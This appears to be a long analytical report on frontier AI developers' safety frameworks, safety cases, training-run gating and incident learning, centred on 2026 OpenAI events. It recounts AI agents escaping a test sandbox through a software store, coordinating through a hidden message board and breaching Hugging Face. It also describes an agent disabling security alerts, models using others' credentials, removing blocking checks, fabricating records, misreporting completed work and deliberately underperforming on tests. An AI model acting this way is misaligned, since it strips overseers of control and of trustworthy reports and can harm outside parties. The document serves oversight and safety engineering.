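4. *The rule if the safeguard is missing.* Anthropic may use a temporary measure if it gives the same level of assurance, for instance by blocking some answers or sending biology questions to a weaker model. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, may approve this. If no such measure is good enough, Anthropic must withdraw the model and offer a less capable one. If the problem is security against theft, it must delete the model's weights, the file of learned numbers that would let someone else run it. It must also pause the training of any model that is as capable or more so, until the security standard is in place.

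The second step requires Anthropic to show that its researchers *cannot* get sufficiently useful help from the model, so an inconclusive test should count against the model. Anthropic strengthened its protections in 2025 because of such a result. The fourth step is much more concrete than the first two, which rely on words such as "significantly" and "sufficiently", but it applies only once someone has decided that the threshold has been reached.

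Choosing a baseline is also difficult. With a fixed baseline, such as the internet of 2023, a careful developer might hold back a model even though competitors were already selling something just as dangerous. The alternative is to count only the risk a new model adds to what is already available, but small increases can compound. Suppose each new model gives an attacker 5% more help than the best existing one, and every developer considers 5% acceptable. After ten such releases, attackers have about 63% more help than at the start (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63), although no developer has broken its own rule. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep" and treats the choice between the two baselines as an open question.

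### What remained ad hoc

Most thresholds fell well short of the British government's standard that different observers should agree. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared five of the most established frameworks with international risk management standards. They found that the frameworks often do not state explicitly why a threshold is set where it is, or how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, if a model raises the share of novices who complete a laboratory task from 20% to 30%, it may be unclear from a framework whether that counts as "significant" help.

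Numerical criteria can solve this problem but leave a worse one if they are too lenient. xAI's framework has unusually precise criteria. To be deployed, a model must answer fewer than 5% of restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and its dishonesty rate on a test called MASK must be below 50%. Anyone with the results could apply these rules, but a model that was dishonest 49% of the time would pass the second one, and it's hard to see why that should be acceptable.

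The timing of assessments improved unevenly across developers. By 2025 Microsoft and Amazon had committed to some testing during training, and Naver aimed to evaluate its systems every three months, or sooner if their performance had grown sixfold. Google DeepMind also planned parts of its assessment for different points in development, but only the first external deployment of a new frontier model definitely required a risk assessment, and by then the company's own staff may have been using the model for months.

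Few frameworks dealt with internal use directly. The second version of OpenAI's framework covered agents deployed only inside the company if they substantially advanced the frontier. Google DeepMind required a review before large-scale internal deployment of models that had reached its threshold for automating AI research. For models that had reached a misuse threshold, such as one for biological weapons, the corresponding rule mentioned only external deployment. This is partly reasonable because a company's own researchers are unlikely to build a weapon, but the rule gives less protection against a dishonest employee or a model that does something harmful unprompted.

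Ziosi and colleagues point out that most frameworks also don't explicitly address the need for enough money and staff to carry out risk management, even though risk management standards stress it. A policy that requires a full assessment every six months has little effect if the few people who can run one are still busy with the previous model.

### Early, late and missing frameworks

METR looks for nine elements in each framework: capability thresholds, security for model weights, deployment safeguards, a rule for halting deployment, a rule for halting development, tests that draw out a model's full abilities, a testing schedule, accountability, and a procedure for updates. The results of its December 2025 comparison are below.

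| Developer | Elements present | Elements missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, G42 | 9 | None |
| Amazon | 8 | Halting development |
| Magic | 7 | Halting deployment, full-ability tests |
| xAI | 6 | Halting development, full-ability tests, schedule |
| Naver | 5 | Thresholds, weight security, halting development, full-ability tests |
| NVIDIA | 5 | Thresholds, halting deployment, full-ability tests, schedule |
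| Cohere | 4 | Thresholds, both halting rules, full-ability tests, schedule |

The three earliest adopters' frameworks contain every element on METR's list, partly because METR drew up the list from those frameworks. Meta, Microsoft and G42 also include every element, so later frameworks were not necessarily less complete. If anything, later adopters had an easier task because they had earlier frameworks to copy. The element most often missing is a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities. Without it, a company may mistake a model's refusal to help for an inability to do so.

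Some of the gaps are defensible. Cohere sells to businesses, and its framework concentrates on problems such as malware, insecure code and discrimination. Magic, which makes coding models, promised a full set of dangerous-capability tests, but only after its models exceeded 50% on a public coding benchmark. G42, from the United Arab Emirates, presumes that its model is below a threshold if it does worse on relevant benchmarks than another company's model that is definitely below it. G42's rule saves a smaller developer a lot of expensive testing, but a mistake in one company's assessment can spread to others that never ran the test.

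Between March and December 2025, the contents of the frameworks changed a little. xAI replaced its draft with a final version and gained a rule for halting deployment. METR also credited NVIDIA with a rule for halting development, which it had not done before. It is unclear how many of these changes were new promises and how many came from METR reading the same text differently.

None of the twelve developers is Chinese, although the Chinese company Zhipu AI was among the original signatories at Seoul. This is weak evidence about how much Chinese developers test, since METR counts only published policies of one kind. Published thresholds make it easier for outsiders to hold a developer to account. If Anthropic released a model above CBRN-3 without the required protection, a critic could quote the rule it had broken, whereas a critic of a developer with no published thresholds would first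 have to argue about what the rule should have been.

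## How is safety checking built into training, internal use and release?

Most safety frameworks apply their strictest rules at release, but a model can do harm before then. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 during an internal test, and one of the models behind them had never been on sale. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compares the incident to a new aircraft crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't passengers. The article also describes less dramatic dangers, such as a dishonest employee misusing a test version that lacks the usual refusals, or a model that writes its developer's research code distorting the experiments used to judge the next model.

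The AI Security Institute, the British government's research body on AI risk, similarly argues in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, especially now that risks emerge during development.

Tests during training were already typical of the three policies in an early edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. A newer rule requires a model to pass a review before it gets more access, even if only the developer's own staff will use it.

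### From training to release at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. The review covers the safeguards as well as the model, since a model that is safe enough in a sealed environment may not be safe enough with access to the company's email.

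In the research stage, OpenAI trains and tests the model in sandboxes. It can't yet rely on the model's alignment, meaning its tendency to act as its developers intend, so it depends mainly on containment and monitoring. Frontier training runs have no live internet access. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the research environment, hoping to find gaps before a model in training does.

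Evaluations at this stage mainly cover alignment and what OpenAI calls monitorability, which is how reliably a monitor can detect bad behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A model that writes in its reasoning that it is going to cheat is more monitorable than one that cheats without mentioning it. A low rate of detected misbehaviour is reassuring only if monitorability is high, because otherwise the monitor may be missing some of the misbehaviour.

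The risks change when employees start using the model for real work. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the same post, staff can then give it access to Slack, code repositories, internal infrastructure and more of the internet. A sandbox offers much less protection against a model that has legitimate access to so much. At this stage, OpenAI relies more on alignment, system-level controls and live monitoring, and looks especially for attempts to get round security restrictions or send sensitive data to the wrong place. It monitors all internal deployments that use tools.

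One incident shows why this stage needs its own checks. A user told an agent not to send Slack messages. The agent took this to include notifications from the monitoring system and disabled the security alerts. A test could easily miss this kind of mistake, because it arose from an ordinary instruction in a workplace that used Slack for both chat and alerts.

Internal use also produces evidence for the release decision, but OpenAI acknowledges that this evidence has limits. Its researchers' work differs from customers' work, safeguards that block an action prevent anyone from seeing what would have followed, and rare failures may take a long time to appear. For example, if a hypothetical model does something destructive once in 10,000 tasks, the chance that staff see no such failure in 10,000 tasks is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. If customers then give it a million tasks a day, it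 will fail this way about 100 times a day.

For external deployment, OpenAI therefore adds other evidence. The system cards for its GPT-6.2 models report fixed tests of whether agents bypass restrictions, mislead users, take destructive or unauthorised actions, or carry out unauthorised requests from other agents. OpenAI also takes real conversations, removes identifying details and asks the new model to continue them. If a conversation involves tools, another model simulates their responses. These situations are more realistic than invented tests, although the model may still notice small inconsistencies in the simulated responses.

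OpenAI also gives "auditor agents" a lot of computing power to search for situations in which a model misbehaves. These agents have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress, and making up replacement records without telling the user. The results show what a model can do under pressure, but not how often it will do it, because the auditor keeps changing the situation until the model misbehaves.

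The post is less definite about who makes the decisions. OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee. The wording doesn't make clear whether these bodies consider every move from research to internal use or only the difficult ones. The combined protections must be "sufficient" for the model's capabilities and access, a criterion that, like most capability thresholds, leaves a lot to judgement.

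### Internal use at other developers

Other developers have tied internal review to particular risks instead of to every change of stage. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison on the forum LessWrong, quotes Anthropic's promise of an "affirmative case" that would identify the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explain how the company had reduced them to acceptable levels. Anthropic would take high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board. At Google DeepMind, a model that reaches an alert threshold triggers a response plan, which one or more of the company's internal councils must approve.

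A safety review triggered by every change of stage includes models that nobody expects to be dangerous, whereas one triggered by a threshold depends on a test having detected the danger. But reviewing every model takes up expert time and may become a routine that nobody takes seriously. A sensible process would probably combine a short review at every stage with a much deeper one at a threshold. Google DeepMind's rule on large-scale internal use relies on a threshold alone. Meta has rules for halting development as well as deployment, so in principle it can also intervene before release.

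Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Version 3 centres on Risk Reports, in which the company assesses its risks, and Frontier Safety Roadmaps, in which it sets out planned improvements. It also dropped an earlier pledge to pause. Unlike a system card, a report on the company's overall risk can cover a model that only staff use and that may never be released. A roadmap gives outsiders dates and goals to check later. But neither document acts as a gate unless somebody has to stop work when the report's findings are bad or the company misses a goal on the roadmap.

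### The parts of a safety case

A review can examine a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to use a safety case to explain why a system is safe enough to develop, as well as to deploy.

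A safety case has four basic parts:

- The *claim* is the statement that the developer wants others to accept, such as "this model cannot break into a well-defended company network without expert help".
- The *context* sets the conditions under which the claim is supposed to hold, including the version of the model, the tools it has, who can use it and for how long.
- The *evidence* consists of test results, records from training, reports from monitoring and similar data.
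- The *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim. It usually breaks the claim into smaller claims until each is small enough to test.

People tend to neglect the argument connecting evidence to a safety claim because the conclusion seems obvious once they have the evidence. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published template that bases the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack directly on evidence, without such an argument. A low test score doesn't support that claim unless someone explains why the tests resemble real attacks and why a skilled attacker couldn't get much better performance from the same model.

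The context in which a model is used matters just as much. Suppose a developer shows that a model is safe for staff to use when it can read code but not change it. If an engineer gives it permission to change code three months later, the evidence is still sound, but the safety claim no longer covers what the model is doing.

Most safety cases for frontier models use some mixture of arguments from inability, safeguards and alignment. The inability argument is the simplest. If the model can't do the harmful thing, it doesn't matter much who uses it or whether it is aligned.

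### An inability argument with numbers

Suppose a developer wants to defend the claim about company networks (the numbers here are invented). It tests the model in a closed environment on 200 tasks, each of which is one step in an attack. The model solves 60, or 30%. Before the test, security experts judged that a model scoring below 50% couldn't combine the steps into a complete attack, so 50% is the threshold.

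The gap of 20 percentage points may be smaller than it looks, because the testers may not have found the best prompts or tools. Outsiders later found ways to raise the scores of three earlier models by 4, 7 and 12 points. To be cautious, the developer adds the largest of these increases, 12 points, to the current model's score.

The 200 tasks are also only a sample of the tasks an attacker might face. For a score *p* on *n* tasks, the usual 95% margin of error is

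1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.96 × √(0.3 × 0.7/200) ≈ 0.064,

or 6.4 points. The cautious estimate of the model's ability is therefore

30 + 12 + 6.4 = 48.4%.

The claim holds, but only by 1.6 points. It would still just hold with 63 solved tasks, but with 64 the estimate would be 32 + 12 + 6.5 = 50.5%, and the claim would fail. It would also fail if better prompting added 14 points instead of 12. If attackers' methods improve by another point each month after release, the claim will last less than two months, so the developer should give it an expiry date.

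The calculation doesn't correct for a wrong threshold. If the experts were wrong, and a moderately skilled person could supply the steps that the model fails, a score of 40% might already be dangerous. The calculation also doesn't account for a model that recognises the test and deliberately does badly. The 12 points came from earlier models that were presumably trying, so they don't measure how much ability a model might hide. An inability argument therefore depends on a modest alignment claim, that the model made a real effort.

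### When the model is able to do harm

If a developer can't show that a model is unable to do something harmful, it can argue that safeguards such as filters, monitors or containment would prevent the harm. Most of the evidence then comes from people or other models trying to get past the safeguards. Many of these arguments, including OpenAI's, rely on several layers of protection so that others can help if one fails.

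Layered safeguards help most when they fail for different reasons. If a filter misses 5% of attacks, a monitor misses 10%, and their failures are independent, only 0.5% of attacks get past both. But if every attack that gets past the filter also gets past the monitor, 5% get through and the monitor adds no protection. A good safety argument based on safeguards therefore needs results from test attacks on the whole system, as well as a failure rate for each part.

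The third option is to argue from alignment, that the model could do harm and might get past the safeguards, but wouldn't try. This is hard to show because the developer has to rule out a disposition that might appear only in unusual circumstances. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes a useful breakdown from the plans for an outside assessment by Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. Apollo will examine four claims:

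1. Training did not give the model an incentive to subvert its developer's intentions.
2. Strong tests and simulated attacks do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. The reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The third claim is weak without the fourth, because a monitor that couldn't recognise an attempt would detect none even if some occurred. The first is useful because it doesn't depend on detecting attempts, but researchers still understand only part of how training shapes a model's behaviour.

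This helps to explain why OpenAI's process gives different arguments more weight at different stages. In the research stage, the company relies mostly on an argument from safeguards. As the model gets more access, the company has to rely more on an argument from alignment. Inability arguments lose value over time, since a more capable model will eventually pass the tests. Uncomfortably, developers have to rely on the alignment argument most when a mistake would affect the most people.

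### Permission to train

OpenAI first applied this kind of caution to a whole training run before it had written rules for doing so. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the company held back its largest planned frontier reinforcement learning run while it used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and validate its safeguards. This is a reasonable way to gather evidence with less compute, although a larger run may produce behaviour that the smaller ones did not.

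About six weeks later, on 28 September, OpenAI published guidelines in which it said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. For now, this documentation can fall short of a full safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". The guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not internal or external deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

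The technical part starts with the training tasks. Agents and human reviewers look for flawed tasks that would let a model earn a high score by cheating, because training would reward the cheating. The automated graders shouldn't see the model's step-by-step reasoning, because the model could lose points for writing down a bad intention and learn to leave it out. Monitors would then lose one of their best sources of information. The guidelines also call for limits on how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and for records of agents' actions that nobody can alter.

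The rules on decisions are more unusual. Bu Shuqing reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, that another member of the team must write a dissent once the safety case is complete. That person looks for flaws in the argument and makes their own estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the run. The leaders in charge of the run are answerable for the safety case in their performance reviews.

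The approval can also lapse. If someone discovers a problem that might invalidate the safety case, such as a new security hole, a prearranged plan pauses all affected runs. According to IT之家, OpenAI had recently stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after a model in training used a flaw in the network settings to get limited internet access on 20 September.

Giving each reviewer a veto is a strong rule in principle, because a majority can't simply overrule the head of safety. But all the named reviewers are senior people at the company whose run they would be stopping. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, would like to give vetoes to the board and technical staff too, so that power isn't concentrated at one level of management. This would make it harder for a few executives to persuade one another to let a run proceed. It would also make frivolous vetoes more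 likely, though a company might accept some of those to stop a dangerous run.

In September OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI said researchers must link every research job in which a model acts as an agent to an approved safety case. This is OpenAI's own claim, but if the system really refuses jobs without approval, this decision right has moved from the defined stage to the built-in stage. The company can't have reached its "north star" for every research job in six weeks, so "safety case" here probably means the simpler documentation.

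The table below puts OpenAI's stated checks in order.

| Point in the model's life | Main checks | What a bad result can change |
|---|---|---|
| Before frontier reinforcement learning | Safety case and dissent; review of training tasks; attacks on the sandbox | A senior reviewer can veto the run, or staff repair the task or sandbox first |
| During training | Signs of misalignment across training steps; monitorability; live monitoring | Staff can modify or pause the run, and an unanswered priority alert pauses it automatically |
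| After training, before internal use | Safety review of the model and its safeguards | The model stays in the research environment |
| During internal use | Monitoring of all uses that involve tools | Staff can restrict access and add new tests |
| Before release | Capability thresholds; alignment tests; simulated use; auditor agents | The company can add safeguards or withhold the model |
| After release | Monitoring and investigation of incidents | The results feed into later risk assessments |

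### What safety engineers object to

Feakins, Habli and Morgan work at the University of York, which has a long tradition of research on safety cases. They support using safety cases for AI, but argue that much of the existing work uses the term without following enough of the method.

Their main complaint is that safety cases for AI start too late. In older industries, a safety case begins with the design of a system and continues until it leaves service. In much of the AI literature, it instead begins once the model exists and depends on whether tests have found anything wrong. An aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design. They also fire birds into it before approval, but no one would accept an engine merely because it had survived that test.

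Developers make decisions that affect safety before there is a model to test. They can remove some material about weapons from the training data, for example, or reject a design that performs better but makes the model's reasoning harder to read. A safety case that starts after training can record the results of these choices, but it comes too late to improve them. Tests of the finished model still have to provide more of the evidence than they would for an engine, because engineers choose the shape of a turbine blade for known reasons, whereas training produces behaviour that nobody specified. Feakins and colleagues accept part of this argument and expect many of their field's quantitative methods to work poorly on frontier AI.

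OpenAI's guidelines answer some of this criticism, because they require a safety argument before the run and a new decision if something undermines that argument. But they leave out pretraining and everything after training. Feakins and colleagues object to splitting up the model's life in this way, and they criticise a separate proposal for a "pretraining safety case" on the same grounds. The stages affect each other. For example, one team might show that reinforcement learning doesn't reward deception, and another might later give the model a tool that makes deception much more useful. In defence of the guidelines, a partial safety case is still useful if developers would never finish a complete one, and several recent problems arose in reinforcement learning. But if the stages are assessed separately, someone must be responsible for the gaps between the assessments.

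Another objection, from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, is that writing a case for safety has bad effects on how people reason, so developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. A team that must argue that its run is safe before starting it has an incentive to notice the evidence in favour. Feakins and colleagues reply that this is "paper safety", a long-recognised way of doing safety cases badly, and that preparing a proper case involves gathering evidence about risks throughout development. That is a fair description of good practice, but a company in a hurry may not follow it. OpenAI's written dissent is a more practical answer, if the person who writes it has enough time and access and doesn't expect to suffer for it.

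Opinions also differ on which dangers a safety case should cover. One influential framework defines a catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether this means that a wrong goal learned in training becomes a hazard only when the expected damage reaches a billion dollars. Safety engineers would normally call it a hazard from the start, then estimate how likely and how severe the harm might be.

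They would also want a systematic way to find hazards. Simon Mylius's *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) reports that frontier developers do not describe any structured method in detail. STPA (systems-theoretic process analysis) is one such method. The analyst maps who or what controls each process and what information they receive, then considers how each control action could go wrong. It could be missing when needed, do harm, come too early or too late, or end too soon or last too long.

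Under OpenAI's guidelines, a priority alert automatically pauses the training run if nobody acknowledges it in time.

- The pause might be *missing* because a tired engineer acknowledges the alert out of habit and never looks at it.
- It might *do harm* by stopping an agent halfway through a change to an important system.
- It might come *too late*, because an agent can do a lot before the deadline passes.
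- It might *end too soon*, if staff restart the run before they have found the cause.

The first of these is easy to miss when checking only whether the automatic pause works. OpenAI's August rules already covered part of it. According to Help Net Security, when an alert suggests that a model has probably crossed an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Requiring staff to show that the alert is false is better than requiring them only to acknowledge it, though 30 minutes may still be long for a fast agent.

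Developers could reply that they already look for hazards in other ways. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May (OpenAI, 2026), says that risk assessments draw on outside research, experts, experience with other models, monitoring and incident investigations. These sources are sensible, but two teams could use all of them and produce different lists of hazards, with no way to tell which list had a gap. STPA can miss hazards too, because it depends on a good map of the system, and the model is the part people understand least. It is probably most useful for the human and technical controls around the model, which developers can describe properly.

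Even a good analysis leaves some risk. Safety engineers call this residual risk and expect a named person to accept it or pay to reduce it further. In British practice, the risk should be as low as is reasonably practicable, so a company may stop when further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. Feakins and colleagues give the example of work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced the measured rate of scheming (covertly pursuing other goals) from over 10% to under 1%. If a rate of 1% in tests carried over to a million real tasks, there would still be 10,000 cases, and someone would have to decide whether that was acceptable.

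### The release of GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. Mowshowitz quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, who explained the decision to the *Wall Street Journal*. Jain said the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in that it didn't always tell users honestly what it had or hadn't done. It was also more prone to exceed its instructions, going ahead without asking permission and sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

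The case suggests that the final check in OpenAI's process can stop a release. OpenAI held back a finished model it had planned to release, even though its competitor Anthropic had just released a strong one. Holding back a model under that pressure is more convincing than a written promise to do so. The findings are also the kind an alignment test should produce, since they concern what the model does with its abilities and not only how capable it is.

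The case is weaker evidence about how the gate works. Jain explained the decision, but the *Journal*'s account attributes it only to the company, so it is unclear whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended it, whether the board's committee reviewed it, or whether releasing the model would have required someone to overrule a written limit. The account also gives no test scores, so readers can't tell whether the model narrowly missed a standard OpenAI had set beforehand or whether managers held it back after seeing mixed results. Either could be a good decision, but only the first would show that a defined process had worked as written.

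The decision also has a commercial explanation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described it as part of the normal course of business, because the model wouldn't have been good for users. Customers have reason to dislike an agent that lies about finishing its work and does things without asking. Safety and product quality were both reasons for the decision, so it isn't evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that customers loved but that failed a less visible test.

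The gate stopped a product, but OpenAI said it hoped to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning and use it for later GPT-6 models. This could be good practice if researchers find out why the model became more deceptive and correct the cause. But further training could instead teach the model to pass the tests it failed without correcting the behaviour. OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 system cards include tests for misleading users and exceeding permissions, which are close to the two problems Jain described. Better scores on those tests would be encouraging, but showing that the behaviour itself had improved would require new tests that had played no part in the training.

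## How do developers manage safety as a continuing system and learn from incidents?

When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, one check worked on one model. A safety management system should make such checks work repeatedly and improve them after they fail. The best-known system of this kind is aviation's, and the incidents of 2026 show how much of it frontier developers have in place.

### Aviation's four parts

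US airlines have had to run a safety management system under a rule that dates from 2015. In 2023 the US aviation regulator, the FAA, proposed extending the rule to aircraft makers and smaller operators. The proposal, the FAA's *Safety Management Systems*, lists four essential parts:

- *Safety policy* sets out the organisation's commitments and who is responsible for them. The FAA wanted to add a code of ethics making clear that safety comes first.
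- *Safety risk management* is the search for hazards before they cause harm, followed by an estimate of the risk and a choice of controls.
- *Safety assurance* is the continuing check on whether those controls work.
- *Safety promotion* covers training and communication, including whether staff know how to report a problem.

Information has to move between these parts. Suppose an airline's flight recorders show that 4% of its landings at one airport are too fast, compared with 1% elsewhere. The recordings don't show why, so the airline reads its pilots' reports and learns that air traffic controllers there often tell them to descend late. It agrees a new procedure with the controllers and checks the recordings again six months later. If the figure is still 4%, either the correction failed or the airline identified the wrong cause, and it has to start again. The loop has five steps: monitor,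 report, find the cause, correct, and check that the correction worked. The last step is the easiest to skip because by then everyone believes they have solved the problem.

Learning from incidents depends on people reporting things that may embarrass them. An AI engineer who realises that she set up a test environment wrongly is in much the same position as a pilot who landed too fast. Airlines must have a confidential reporting system that doesn't punish those who use it. NASA also runs a national system, funded by the FAA, which received more than 106,000 reports in 2023 and publishes them without identifying details, according to the National Academies.

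A company is also responsible for risks that come from its suppliers. In 1996 a contractor gave 144 expired oxygen generators to the airline ValuJet without safety caps, and with labels that led the airline's workers to think they were empty. The generators started a fire in flight and the aircraft crashed. Investigators blamed the contractor, and also ValuJet for failing to oversee it. The National Academies conclude that companies can outsource parts and labour but not the safety risk that comes with them. This applies to AI developers too, since they run their tests on other companies' software and cloud services.

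### What frontier developers have

Frontier developers have counterparts to all four parts, though outsiders can see some much better than others.

| Part | What a developer may have | What outsiders mostly can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | A safety framework, a responsible executive, an advisory group, a board committee | How often leaders overrule their advisers |
| Risk management | Capability thresholds, safety cases, reviews before a model gets more access | The full list of hazards, and which ones staff dismissed |
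| Assurance | Monitoring, incident investigations, internal audit, change control | Audit findings, and how many corrections staff complete |
| Promotion | Training, drills, ways to report problems | How many reports staff make, and what happens to them and to their reports |

Public evidence is strongest for policy and weakest for promotion. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, and OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group and a board committee. On promotion, OpenAI's 2023 beta framework gave one team the job of managing safety drills and the advisory group the job of maintaining a fast-track process for emergencies, but there seems to be no public record of how any drill went. In September 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that the company was introducing a new process for staff to report safety issues internally. Staff probably had other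 ways to raise concerns before that, but an internal reporting system is a basic requirement in aviation.

Change control is a procedure for deciding who may change a system and what they must check again afterward. OpenAI introduced a form of it in November 2026 with a system called Control Room. Each research job gets an identification number, and the service that runs the models checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission to continue. Raj reports that the service refuses all requests if Control Room fails. This is a good design because a broken safety control stops the work instead of letting it continue unchecked. Control Room doesn't settle how staff decide that a change to a model or its tools has made the old safety case invalid.

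Some developers are also certified under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI in an organisation. Like other ISO management standards, it requires a policy, defined responsibilities, risk assessment, internal audit, management review and correction of failures. Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. A certificate is useful because an outside auditor has checked that these processes exist and that people use them, but it is weaker evidence about severe risks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard mainly addresses narrow AI, systems built for particular tasks. A certificate also covers only activities within its stated scope, so readers would have to check whether that includes training and internal tests, where most of the incidents below began.

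### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack. It had switched off some of their usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The models ran as agents in a closed environment without direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages from Artifactory, a shared store developed by JFrog and hosted by OpenAI. The agents escaped through this store and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models and data, because they inferred that it might hold solutions to their test.

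The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a note for other agents in the software store. Others soon begin to use it as a message board. |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the store. Around this time, an internal team notices some of the activity. |
| 27 June | After a security alert, responders find the message board and link it to the hacking test. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
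| 4–6 July | The store breaks down under the agents' activity. Responders find that agents have taken administrator control, rebuild the store and block the routes they know about. |
| 7–8 July | Hacking tests resume, and agents reach the internet again. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unidentified AI agent. |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests. |
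| 20 July | OpenAI realises that its agents were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the research model mainly responsible, along with related models. |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces new monitoring and a two-week pause in some of its training. |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report. METR and Redwood Research publish an independent one. |
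| 20 September | Another model in training gets limited internet access. OpenAI halts training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. |
| 9 November | OpenAI announces Control Room. |
| 18 November | OpenAI publishes its account of how it manages risk from training to release. |

OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about the attack as a worried customer, asking whether its own data were affected. OpenAI dates this contact to 17 July, but *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates it to 16 July. Hugging Face had meanwhile reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

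The intervals between these events show where the loop was slow.

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First internet access through the store, 26 May | Alert of 19 July | 54 days |
| Alert of 27 June | First successful attack on Hugging Face, 11 July | 14 days |
| Rebuilt store goes online, 6 July | Agents reach the internet again, 8 July | 47 hours |
| First successful attack on Hugging Face | Alert of 19 July | 8 days |
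| Hugging Face's disclosure | OpenAI recognises its own role | 4 days |
| Alert of 19 July | OpenAI starts stopping the tests | 5½ hours |
| OpenAI recognises its own role | Public announcement | 1 day |
| OpenAI recognises its own role | Technical report | 37 days |
| OpenAI recognises its own role | Lapse of 20 September | 62 days |

OpenAI took far too long to understand what had happened, though it acted fairly quickly once it did. Poor monitoring only partly explains the delay. The monitoring worked on 27 June, when an alert went off and the responders correctly traced it to agents using the store as a message board and a route into the network. Someone then judged that the test could continue, which may have seemed reasonable at the time because the test was supposed to measure hacking. A written rule that unapproved communication between agents stops a test would have removed the need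 for that judgement, and might have stopped the test two weeks before the break-in.

The next chance came on 5 July, when the responders took the store offline, removed a shared password from new jobs, blocked the weak points they had found and reported the flaw to JFrog. This was competent security work, but it was a local repair that treated the problem as a fault in one piece of software. The leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know about the message board or see why it mattered. The tests restarted on 7 July, and agents were soon using a different flaw in the same store. The National Academies quote the psychologist James Reason on organisations that rarely fail: "Instead of making local repairs, they look for system reforms."

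Because of the delay, OpenAI trained some of the agents while the message board and the route to the internet were still available. Those models may have learned to look for such things, which repairing the store could not undo. When the company later searched the records of one training run, it found that the rate of serious cases of unauthorised communication had risen sharply while the overall rate had stayed fairly constant, so a simple count of incidents would not have shown the change.

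Independent reviewers covered only part of this history. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Their 91-page report focuses on how the agents collaborated. Those dates exclude the decision of 27 June, the repair of 5 and 6 July and the response after 19 July, so most of what is publicly known about OpenAI's management of the incident comes from OpenAI. The company deserves credit for publishing the embarrassing advice not to stop the test and for admitting that some early signals could have led to an earlier response, but it also decided which questions the independent reviewers would answer.

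### Did the corrections work?

OpenAI had not applied the monitoring it used for some other work to the model mainly responsible for the breach. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI then required monitoring for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. From 7 August, 18 days after it recognised its role in the breach, it also monitored all use of Astra with tools.

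OpenAI says in its technical report that its new monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim after learning what to look for. An earlier alert would also have achieved little if staff had reacted as they did on 27 June. The more important change is probably the August rule that puts the burden of proof on staff who want to continue after a serious alert.

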